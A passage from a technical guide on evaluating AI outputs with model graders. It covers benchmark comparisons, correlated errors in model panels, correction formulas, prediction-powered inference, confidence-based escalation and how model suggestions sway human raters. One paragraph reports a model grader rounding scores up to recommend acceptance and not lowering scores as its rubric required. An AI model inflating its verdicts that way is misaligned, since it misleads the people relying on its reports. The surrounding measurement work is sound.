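| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
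| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scores about the same as the best models of early 2026 on the preference test, MT-Bench, but almost 30 points lower on the correctness test, JudgeBench. A developer who had looked only at MT-Bench might have chosen GPT-4o to grade mathematics. But the newer models' JudgeBench scores don't show how well they would grade work beyond their own ability, because they can probably solve most of the questions themselves. For such work, there is often no reference solution to give them either.

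### How much the task matters

A grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human judgements, and compared 11 models with them. On the sets with fixed categories, GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28. It reached 0.84 on judging which answer followed an instruction, but fell to 0.58 when the examples were designed to mislead. On one set of judgements about the safety of conversations, it was −0.24, worse than chance.

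People disagreed about safety too, and on that last set a single rater's kappa with the combined human judgement was only 0.27. But human disagreement explains only part of the variation, because on many tasks the models did clearly worse than a single person. On graded scales, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, though they call this speculative. Asking the models to reason first or giving them examples didn't reliably help.

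These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would surely score higher on some of the tasks, but the variation remains. More than half of Norman and colleagues' 21 graders moved at least four places in rank between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench.

### Why a panel of models helps less than a panel of people

Shared mistakes limit how much a majority vote can improve accuracy, whether the voters are people or models. Developers often hope to avoid such mistakes by using a panel of models from different companies.

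Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence supported, contradicted or left open another. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. For each model, Kohli recorded which items it got wrong, and then calculated how strongly these errors correlated between each pair of models. A correlation of 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean identical ones. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

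effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation. When *r* is 0.391, a panel of any size supplies fewer than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. Kohli estimates from simulated panels that ten people would supply between four and six on such questions.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of those. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

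Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped. On some tasks the best single model clearly beat the panel, but finding that model requires human labels.

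The correlation depends on the models and the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured 0.206 among ten open models, so their ten votes carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. An evaluator who treats the votes as independent will understate the uncertainty, because the margin of error should be about 1.7 times as wide. More encouragingly, Peng and colleagues found that the leading models made mostly different mistakes. Their errors still overlapped more than independent errors would, but in that study the criteria were clear and the models were newer than most of Kohli's.

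The OpRaise results show how shared errors can look like reliability. The three models' marks agreed closely with one another and changed little when a model marked the same essay again. Both kinds of agreement were stronger than the agreement between the models' marks and the examiners' marks.

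## Testing a model grader against people and correcting its scores

OpRaise needed the examiners' marks to show that its three models were less accurate than their agreement suggested. Comparing a grader with people also shows how often it makes each kind of mistake, and an evaluator can use those error rates to correct the grader's scores.

### Drawing the calibration set

Suppose a company has 1,000 replies from each of two customer-service chatbots, A and B, and a model grader decides whether each reply solves the customer's problem. To test the grader, people grade some of the replies too. This calibration set should be a random draw from the replies the company wants to score. An older chatbot's replies might contain different mistakes that the grader is better or worse at spotting.

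The raters should work blind, as in any audit. The company should also leave out of the test any replies it used to write the grader's instructions. If a developer keeps rewording the instructions until the grader matches people on 100 replies, the instructions will fit those replies, and the grader will probably match people less well on others.

The number of labels needed depends mainly on the rarer kind of reply. If the calibration set contains 100 bad replies and the grader fails 70 of them, its specificity is 70%, give or take 9 percentage points. With 20 bad replies, the margin is 20 points, which is too wide to tell a good grader from a poor one. A random sample of 200 replies from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would contain only about 20 bad ones.

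The company should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each criterion, because a grader that reliably checks whether a reply states the right refund period may be poor at judging its tone. Error rates can also differ between the models being graded. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 predict which of two answers visitors to Chatbot Arena had preferred. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 82% of Claude Opus 4's wins and 64% of its losses against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 64% of its wins and 50% of its losses against Qwen3-235B. These rates come from about 40 to 50 votes per pair of models, so chance may explain part of the difference.

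### Could the grader replace a rater?

A developer may simply want to know whether the grader could take the place of one of the raters. An agreement rate or a kappa doesn't settle this, because no particular value counts as good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes or a no. It needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items. With three doctors who have all judged the same 100 medical replies, it would work like this:

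1. Set one doctor aside, say Dr Adams.
2. For each reply, count how many of the other two doctors agree with the grader, and how many agree with Adams.
3. Work out the share of replies on which the grader did at least as well as Adams, and the share on which Adams did at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance from Adams's share, because a doctor costs more than a model. Calderon and colleagues used 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers.
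5. Use a t-test to check whether the grader's share is significantly higher than Adams's reduced share. If it is, the grader beats Adams.
6. Repeat this for each of the other doctors, and tighten the threshold for significance to allow for the extra tests.
7. Pass the grader if it beats at least half of the doctors.

The allowance can let the grader win even when the doctor does better. Suppose that, out of 100 replies, the grader does at least as well as Adams on 82, and Adams does at least as well as the grader on 90. Adams is then better on 18 replies and the grader on only 10, but the test subtracts the 20-point allowance from Adams's 90%, and the grader wins by 82% to 70%. A grader that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but may be somewhat worse than a doctor.

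Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some version of the instructions. Two models could get very different results even when ordinary statistics, such as correlation, were similar. On images of skin lesions, GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.67 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's at 0.73, but GPT-4o beat none of the six raters and Gemini beat them all.

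Failing the test doesn't prove that a grader is bad. GPT-4o did at least as well as the average expert on 77% of the items in each of two datasets. It passed on the one with about 640 items per expert but failed on the one with 82, which may well be because the sample was smaller. A pass can also mislead, because the test uses the other raters' verdicts as the standard. If all three doctors overlook the same danger, a grader that also overlooks it will score higher than one that notices it.

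Evaluators often have verdicts from many people who each graded a different part of the data. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to this situation. It repeatedly draws random sets of items, forms a panel of a few human verdicts for each item, and swaps one for the model's verdict. The model passes if the verdicts in the mixed panels agree with each other about as well as those in the all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the set-ups tried on real data, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

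For a less formal comparison in *GDPval*, OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to choose between a model's work and a professional's, as human experts did. A pair of verdicts scored 1 if they matched, 0 if they preferred opposite works, and 0.5 if only one was a tie. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and a human expert, and 70.8% between two human experts.

A five-point gap is substantial when a grader that tossed a coin would score 50%. If there are no ties and all errors are independent, as in the calculation for TASTE, agreement of 70.8% means that an expert is right about 82% of the time, and the grader's 65.7% means that it is right about 74% of the time. The grader would therefore make nearly 50% more mistakes than an expert.

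The comparison also left out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not grade reliably because, for example, they needed internet access or a programming language it couldn't run. Agreement with experts was lower on work by OpenAI's own strongest models, perhaps because the grader favoured related models. The experts also agreed less with one another about strong models, whose work was harder to distinguish from a person's. OpenAI still recommended expert grading.

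### Correcting the score

Even a grader that passes such a test can give misleading scores. Suppose the company's grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it passes 90% of the good replies and 30% of the bad ones:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are truly good | 50% | 60% |
| Good replies that pass, as a share of all replies | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% |
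| Bad replies that pass, as a share of all replies | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% |
| Raw pass rate | 60% | 66% |

The raw scores flatter both chatbots and shrink B's lead from 10 points to 6. To undo this, let *g* be the true rate, *r* the raw pass rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The table's arithmetic, which is also the equation behind Jain and colleagues' regression, is

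r = g × s + (1 − g) × (1 − c) = g × (s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

Solving for the true rate gives

g = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For chatbot A this is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%, and for chatbot B it is 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for model graders.

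The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is the factor by which the grader shrinks every difference between models, here 0.6. It is zero for a grader that passes good and bad replies equally often, and then no formula can recover the true rate from the raw one. With this grader, the two kinds of error cancel out when 75% of the replies are good. The raw score is too high below that point and too low above it, so a chatbot with 90% good replies would score 84%.

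The formula can return a rate below 0% or above 100%. This grader passes 30% of bad replies, so a raw pass rate of 25% would give a negative rate. With a large sample, such a result suggests that the error rates don't apply to these replies.

### What the correction costs in precision

The corrected score is less certain than it looks, because the company has only estimated the error rates. Lee and colleagues give this formula for its variance:

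variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − g)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + g² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of replies that only the model graded, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of bad and good replies in the calibration set. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainties in the raw pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Dividing by the square of the shrinking factor enlarges all three.

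For chatbot B, with 1,000 graded replies and a calibration set of 100 bad and 100 good ones:

(0.000224 + 0.000336 + 0.000324) / 0.36 = 0.00246

The square root is 0.0496, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval of about ±9.7 points. If the company had ignored the grader and had people judge 200 random replies, the variance would have been 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 = 0.0012 and the interval ±6.8 points. Even if the model graded an unlimited number of replies, the interval would be ±8.4 points, still wider than with people alone.

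The comparison slightly overstates how much the grader helps, because nobody knows which replies are bad until people have judged them. To find 100 bad replies from chatbot B, raters would have to judge about 250 randomly chosen replies, and those labels alone would give a margin of error of ±6.1 points.

With a better grader, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the interval shrinks to ±4.8 points, and people working alone would need about 400 labels to match it. How accurate the grader must be depends on what share of the chatbot's replies are good. Lee and colleagues show that, with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited graded replies, the corrected score beats human labels alone only if both rates exceed about 85%. That threshold applies when half of the replies are good, which is the most favourable case. If 90% are good, both rates must exceed about 93% by their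 formula.

Reporting the raw score doesn't avoid this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with the same error rates as the company's. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses the human labels only to measure the grader's error rates. If people have judged a random sample of replies, their verdicts also give a direct estimate of the true rate. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses this estimate. It subtracts people's average from the grader's average on the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the grader's average on the remaining replies.

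Suppose the grader passes 66% of chatbot B's 1,000 replies. People and the grader both judge another 200 random replies, and people pass 58% while the grader passes 65%. The grader's pass rate is 7 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 66 − 7 = 59%.

A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much to rely on the grader:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (grader's rate on the 1,000 − grader's rate on the 200)

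Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. A value in between usually gives the narrowest interval. With this grader the best value is about 0.53, and the estimate becomes 58 + 0.53 × (66 − 65) = 58.5%. λ would be smaller for a worse grader, so with large samples PPI++ is never less precise than the human labels alone.

The formulas of Lee and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues give these 95% intervals when the true rate is 60%, people supply 200 labels and the model grades 1,000 other replies:

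| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Correction formula | ±9.7 points | ±4.8 points |
| PPI | ±6.5 points | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 points | ±3.9 points |

Chen and colleagues proved that, with large random samples, PPI is always more precise than the correction formula unless the grader is perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be under the same conditions. The difference matters most with weak graders. In their simulations, when the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the correction formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

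They also compared the methods on the Chatbot Arena votes, using a tenth of the votes as human labels. The 90% intervals for PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 points wide. Those for the correction formula averaged 76 to 96 points, which is nearly useless for a win rate between 0 and 100%. But by a standard calculation, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The graders were so weak on this task that they seem to have saved no human labour.

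Chen and colleagues describe the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels. The main exception is when the calibration set has a different share of good outputs from the set being scored. Suppose the company calibrates on 100 good and 100 bad replies, and people pass 50% of them while the grader passes 60%. PPI then subtracts 10 points from chatbot B's raw score of 66%, which gives 56%, although the true rate is 60%. The correction formula still gives 60%, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many replies of each kind the company chose. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

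A company that can label a random sample of the outputs it wants to score should therefore use PPI++. The correction formula is useful when the labels come from an older or deliberately balanced set, as long as the grader makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on the new outputs as on the labelled ones.

### When the errors differ between models

That condition often fails when an evaluator compares models. Suppose chatbots B and C both give good replies 60% of the time, but C's wrong replies are more persuasive, so the grader catches only 50% of them, compared with 70% of B's. C's raw score is 0.54 + 0.20 = 74%, and B's is 66%. If the company corrects both scores with the error rates it measured on B, C's becomes (0.74 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 73% and B's becomes 60%, which widens C's false lead from 8 points to 13.

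Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) point out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a grader can agree with people on 90% of outputs and still put a model's score up to 10 points too high or too low. If it errs in opposite directions on two models, it can rank them wrongly even when their true scores differ by almost 20 points.

They also marked an exam using GPT-4's answers as the key, 84% of which were right. The candidates were Claude Sonnet and imaginary versions of it with some of its mistakes corrected. The ranking was badly wrong, because an improved version lost a mark whenever it corrected a mistake that GPT-4 had also made.

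Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case with real models. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions whose correct answers were known. It could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Gemma was in fact the more accurate model by 4.8 points, but most of the methods did not find this:

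| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ clearly favoured the right model, and even its interval excluded that model's true lead. With a grader this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so the error may come from an unrepresentative calibration set. Fiedler advises evaluators in this position to weaken their claim rather than pick the method that gives the most convenient answer.

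The warning signs are not always as obvious as they were in biology. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal and Mistral Large's error rates did not differ significantly between them. Correcting both with the same rates still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6. Evaluators should therefore be especially careful about declaring a winner when two models have similar scores.

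Fiedler recommends that evaluators state whether scores are raw or corrected, how many labels they used, and whether they labelled outputs from every model or only one. They should also give the grader's sensitivity and specificity on each model, with margins of error. An evaluator who wants to apply the grader's error rates on one model to another must first label outputs from both to see whether the rates match, so reusing the rates saves less work than it seems to.

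A grader's errors can also depend on a visible feature of the output, such as its length. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the scores for short and long replies separately and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another method that builds the grader's error rates into the estimate, which also has a version for graders whose accuracy is uneven. Each extra group needs its own labels.

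### How many labels a grader can save

In the example with the weaker grader, 200 human labels and 1,000 model verdicts gave the same precision as about 294 human labels. With unlimited model verdicts, the 200 labels would be worth 325 and no more. The greatest possible gain depends on the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's, here called ρ:

greatest gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

For this grader, ρ² is 0.385, which gives a factor of 1.63. For the grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, ρ² is 0.80 and the factor is about 5.

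Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can exceed this limit if the verdicts are pass or fail and the labelled outputs are a random sample. They also proved that the factor can't exceed 2 if the grader's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs the model gets right. This condition roughly means that the grader is no better at judging the work than the model is at doing it.

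For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 outputs right and the grader makes 10 mistakes. The factor is highest, at 1.8, if the grader fails all 10 bad outputs and 10 good ones, so that half of its fails are false alarms. If it instead passes five bad outputs and fails five good ones, the factor drops to 1.25, even though the grader still agrees with people 90% of the time.

The limit held up well in practice. Dorner and colleagues had leading 2024 models judge other models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The possible gain was below 2 except when they judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, the gain with GPT-4 never reached 2. Today's graders are much more accurate, but so are the models they grade, and the limit depends on how accurate the grader is relative to the model.

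A grader can save more when judging is easier than doing the task, for example when it has a reference answer. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises to 4. Having the grader return a probability instead of a pass or fail also helped on MMLU, though not enough to exceed 2 when the model was as strong as the grader. Sampling separately from different groups of outputs rarely did better.

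An evaluator who uses one leading model to grade another's open-ended work should therefore expect to need at least half as many human labels as if people did all the grading, unless there is evidence that the grader is much better at judging the work than the other model is at producing it. When the model being graded is much weaker than the grader, or the task has an answer key, the reduction in labels can be several times larger.

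### Labels chosen by the grader's verdict

All these calculations assume that the grader's verdict did not influence which outputs people labelled. Evaluators often violate this assumption because bad outputs are rare and easier to find among the outputs the grader failed.

Suppose people judge 100 of the replies from chatbot B that the grader passed and 100 that it failed:

| | People pass | People fail | Replies that each one represents |
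|---|---|---|---|
| **100 of the 660 grader passes** | 82 | 18 | 6.6 |
| **100 of the 340 grader fails** | 18 | 82 | 3.4 |

A careless reading of this table gives a sensitivity of 82 / (82 + 18) = 82% and a specificity of 82%, but the true values are 90% and 70%. The correction formula would then put chatbot B's true rate at (0.66 + 0.82 − 1) / (0.82 + 0.82 − 1) = 75%, which is 15 points too high and further off than the raw score.

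To correct this, the company weights each reply by the number of replies it represents. This gives 82 × 6.6 + 18 × 3.4 = 602 good replies out of 1,000, or 60%. The same weights restore the sensitivity to 90% and the specificity to 70%. Properly weighted, the sample would estimate the true rate to within about 6 points, almost as precisely as PPI++. ShellBench's safety figures needed the same correction. But weighting can't correct the estimate if some replies had no chance of being selected, as when staff review only the replies the grader failed.

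### A grader tested on one question and used for another

Comparing a model grader with people tests it only on the question those people answered. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied how often models give in when someone repeats the same harmful request many times. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses into five categories, such as "harmful" and "non-refusal". To test this grader, one of the researchers scored 200 responses as 0, 0.5 or 1 without seeing its verdicts.

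The researcher and the grader agreed on whether a response was a failure (a score of 0 or 0.5) for 80.0% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.60. On the three-level scale they agreed on only 49.0%, with a kappa of 0.24. The grader labelled 77 responses "non-refusal", which was meant to correspond to the middle score, but the researcher gave the middle score to only three of them and the worst score to 57.

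Broadwater and Broadwater therefore used these verdicts only for the yes-or-no question. They also had GPT-4o-mini apply a rubric from another test, StrongREJECT, but did not check the resulting verdicts against people and treat them only as supporting evidence. A reader who remembered only that people had checked the grader on 200 responses could easily assume the check covered the StrongREJECT results too.

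Even the yes-or-no result may not apply to the study's main figures. The grader marked 45% of the 200 responses as failures, but in the main runs it marked only 7.5% of the responses from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.6% of those from Gemma 3n E4B. It labelled exactly 100 of the 200 safe, so Broadwater and Broadwater probably chose the sample partly by the grader's verdicts.

This matters because, of the 110 responses the grader cleared, the researcher judged 23 to be failures. If those 110 were typical, about a fifth of the responses the grader cleared in the main runs would also be failures, and Qwen's true failure rate would be roughly 25%. That estimate is very rough, since one person supplied all the labels and the sample mixes two models. For a better estimate, several people could grade a few hundred cleared responses, drawn at random from each model's main run.

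## Dividing the work between programs, models and people

In a hybrid pipeline, programmatic checks usually run first, and a model grader judges what they can't settle. People then judge the cases that the model escalates, plus a random sample of the cleared responses.

The order mostly runs from least to most expensive. For *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real scientific requests, three models graded every run and could open the agent's files. The 4,806 assessments cost $996.99, about 21 cents each, and took nearly two minutes apiece. Rerunning a test usually costs far less, and an expert's time far more. If the site still accepts an empty password after the bug fix, neither a model nor an engineer needs to judge the note.

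| Stage | What it may decide alone | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic checks | Verifiable criteria, once someone has audited the check | Judgement criteria, and cases where the check breaks or lacks a fact |
| Model grader | Judgement criteria on which it has matched people, when it is confident | Uncertain cases, missing evidence, and scores close to an important threshold |
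| Raters | Escalated cases on which they agree | Disputes, to a senior expert |

People should assign the criteria to these stages, because models sort criteria unreliably. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, keeps the stages strictly separate. Code checks the agent's actions. Code also decides whether a criterion applies when the facts of the scenario settle that, and the model graders must accept the result. *MTVA-Bench* treats the code's results as facts but the graders' scores only as estimates, because no blinded human rating has confirmed those scores.

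Code can also do the arithmetic after a model has graded. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a model audited 23 research projects, and in 17 of them it rounded its average score up just enough to recommend acceptance. In 22 of 23 cases, it also recognised one kind of planted flaw as critical but did not lower the score as far as the rubric required. The paper suggests that models should list their findings and code should compute the verdict.

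Some tasks need a model's judgement before the tests. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), agents move a whole software project to a different set of technologies. A model first checks whether the agent has made the move, presumably because a project that still uses the old technology could pass many of the tests.

The "important threshold" in the table matters most when small errors have large consequences. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared an AI agent's marks for handwritten university exams with human marks. The correlation was 0.97, but the agent's marks were 0.68 higher on average. That difference doesn't affect most students' grades but could lift someone over a grade boundary, so the paper recommends that humans grade exams with totals near a boundary.

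### Escalation by confidence

A grader can escalate the cases it is unsure about, as long as its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that the obvious measures of confidence are poor guides. They asked GPT-4 Turbo which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, whether they used the probability the model assigned to its verdict or asked it to state its confidence.

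Their alternative imitates a panel of five people. The grader judges the new pair five times, and each time it is given five examples of a different person's choices. Its confidence is the average probability for the winning answer. This cut the gap to 9.5 points, but examples with random labels cut it to 11.3, so most of the improvement apparently came from asking the question in several ways rather than from imitating real people.

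The developer then has to decide how confident the grader must be. Suppose the accepted verdicts should match the human majority at least 90% of the time. Jung and colleagues' procedure needs a calibration set, usually about 500 cases in their experiments:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, and count how often the grader disagrees with people on the calibration cases above it.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, using a method that gives too low a bound at most 10% of the time.
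3. If the bound is no higher than 10%, lower the threshold a little and repeat.
4. When the bound exceeds 10%, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose 200 calibration cases have a confidence above 0.95, and the grader disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 adds 60 cases and 9 disagreements. The rate rises to 21 / 260, or 8%, which still looks good enough, but the upper bound rises to about 11%, so the developer keeps 0.95.

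The bound helps the accepted verdicts meet the 90% target. In 1,000 trials with GPT-4 Turbo on summaries of Reddit posts, the verdicts met the target just under half the time when the researchers relied on the raw rate, and 91% of the time when they used the full method.

The full method also uses several graders, each with its own confidence threshold. A cheap model judges first and passes uncertain cases to a stronger one. If the strongest model's confidence is also below its threshold, the case gets no verdict, and in a hybrid pipeline it would go to people. On the summaries, the graders gave verdicts on 55.7% of the cases, which would have left 44% for people to judge. On Chatbot Arena votes, they gave verdicts on 63.2% with a target of 85%, and about 78% with a target of 80%.

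On Chatbot Arena with the 85% target, imitating five people cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every case. Imitating one person cost a third less than asking GPT-4 Turbo and still kept 60.9% of the cases. Today's models would probably keep more.

The cases that graders decline are also harder for people. When three to five people judged each Chatbot Arena pair, on average 90% agreed with the majority on pairs the graders had accepted, compared with 82% on pairs the graders had declined. Cases escalated to people therefore need more than one rater.

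The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are a random draw from the kind of cases the grader will judge. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots and tested on others, the method still met its target in more than 90% of trials. A new subject might be a bigger change than a new chatbot. The guarantee is also an average, so agreement could be 90% overall but 70% on medical questions. It covers only agreement with people, so it does not protect against mistakes that the grader and the raters share.

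At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a similar division of work on factual accuracy. A model with web search and a pool of paid raters checked 1,918 sentences from chatbot responses against labels from more careful raters. The model judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. Raters took over the 280 sentences on which this share was 62% or less:

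| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model, with raters on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The raters were worse than the model overall but better where its confidence was low, so combining the two worked better than using either alone. The measured gain of 1.6 points is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it.

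Escalating only low-confidence answers can't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. These figures imply that the model got about 236 sentences wrong, and that about 125 of those were among the 1,638 it kept.

### Reviewing only the failures

People often look again at an output only when the grader has failed it, perhaps because somebody complains. That can make the overall score worse. Take chatbot B again, with 600 good replies out of 1,000 and a grader whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.7:

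| | Truly good | Truly bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| **Grader fails** | 60 | 280 | 340 |

If people review the 340 failures and make no mistakes, they restore the 60 good outputs. The number of wrong verdicts falls from 180 to 120, but the reported pass rate rises from 66% to 72%, further from the true 60%. This happens because the false accepts and false rejects had partly cancelled out, and people corrected only the false rejects, which had lowered the score.

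A random audit of the passes would reveal the problem, because about 18% of them (120 / 660) are wrong. If people audit 100 passes and find 18 bad ones, the estimated number of good outputs is 60 + 0.82 × 660 = 601. The estimated pass rate is then 60%, give or take about 5 points.

This plan takes 440 human verdicts. If the company only wants the pass rate, people could instead judge 440 randomly chosen outputs without the grader, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Reviewing every failure is worthwhile when individual verdicts matter, for example when each one decides whether a student passes.

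An evaluator can't know in advance whether most of a grader's errors will be among the passes or the failures, so reviewing only one group could miss most of them. When Xu and colleagues tested the grader for LongDS-Bench on equal numbers of passes and fails, most of its errors were among the passes. For *SWE Refactor Bench*, two researchers judged 156 attempts without seeing the grading model's verdicts. They disagreed with the model on 16, and in 14 of those it had marked as a failure a migration that they considered genuine.

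The number of audited cases matters more than their share of the total. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, audited a random 20% of its model graders' results, or 272 items. That is enough to estimate an error rate of a few per cent to within two or three percentage points. People confirmed 261 of the results, but they knew the recorded verdict when they checked each one, which may have made them more likely to agree.

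### When raters see the model's verdict

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly a model's suggestions influence raters. They had 410 people label the themes in quotes from community discussions, such as the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each quote, and some groups saw a model's suggested labels.

The majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested when raters saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them, depending on how the screen presented them. The raters also agreed more with one another. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. An organiser could easily mistake this increased agreement for a sign of good labelling.

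The suggestions also made the model look better. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. Raters applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. The suggestions didn't save time either. Raters took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

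The raters may have been right to follow GPT-4, because a suggestion can alert a rater to an overlooked theme. The study had no independent standard of correctness, so it can't distinguish useful reminders from blind copying.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues could separate them because their sentences had known labels. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they showed different groups of raters different parts of the model's work. Seeing search results and quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right, and did not measurably fall when it was wrong.

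Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% on the sentences the model got right. But on the sentences it got wrong, these raters did significantly worse than unaided ones, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led raters to rely on it too much, despite an on-screen warning that the model could be mistaken.

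The model and people together reached 91.3% accuracy with a majority vote of raters who saw only the evidence, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study and many people could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% over all the sentences. The evidence no longer helped raters on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the model's full output made them less accurate.

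How carefully people check suggestions also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked suggested readings of greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. They accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant entering the right figure. An organiser could therefore make accepting and rejecting a verdict equally demanding, for example by asking for a short reason in both cases. In the same study, a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who had expressed scepticism about AI a week earlier found more of the errors.

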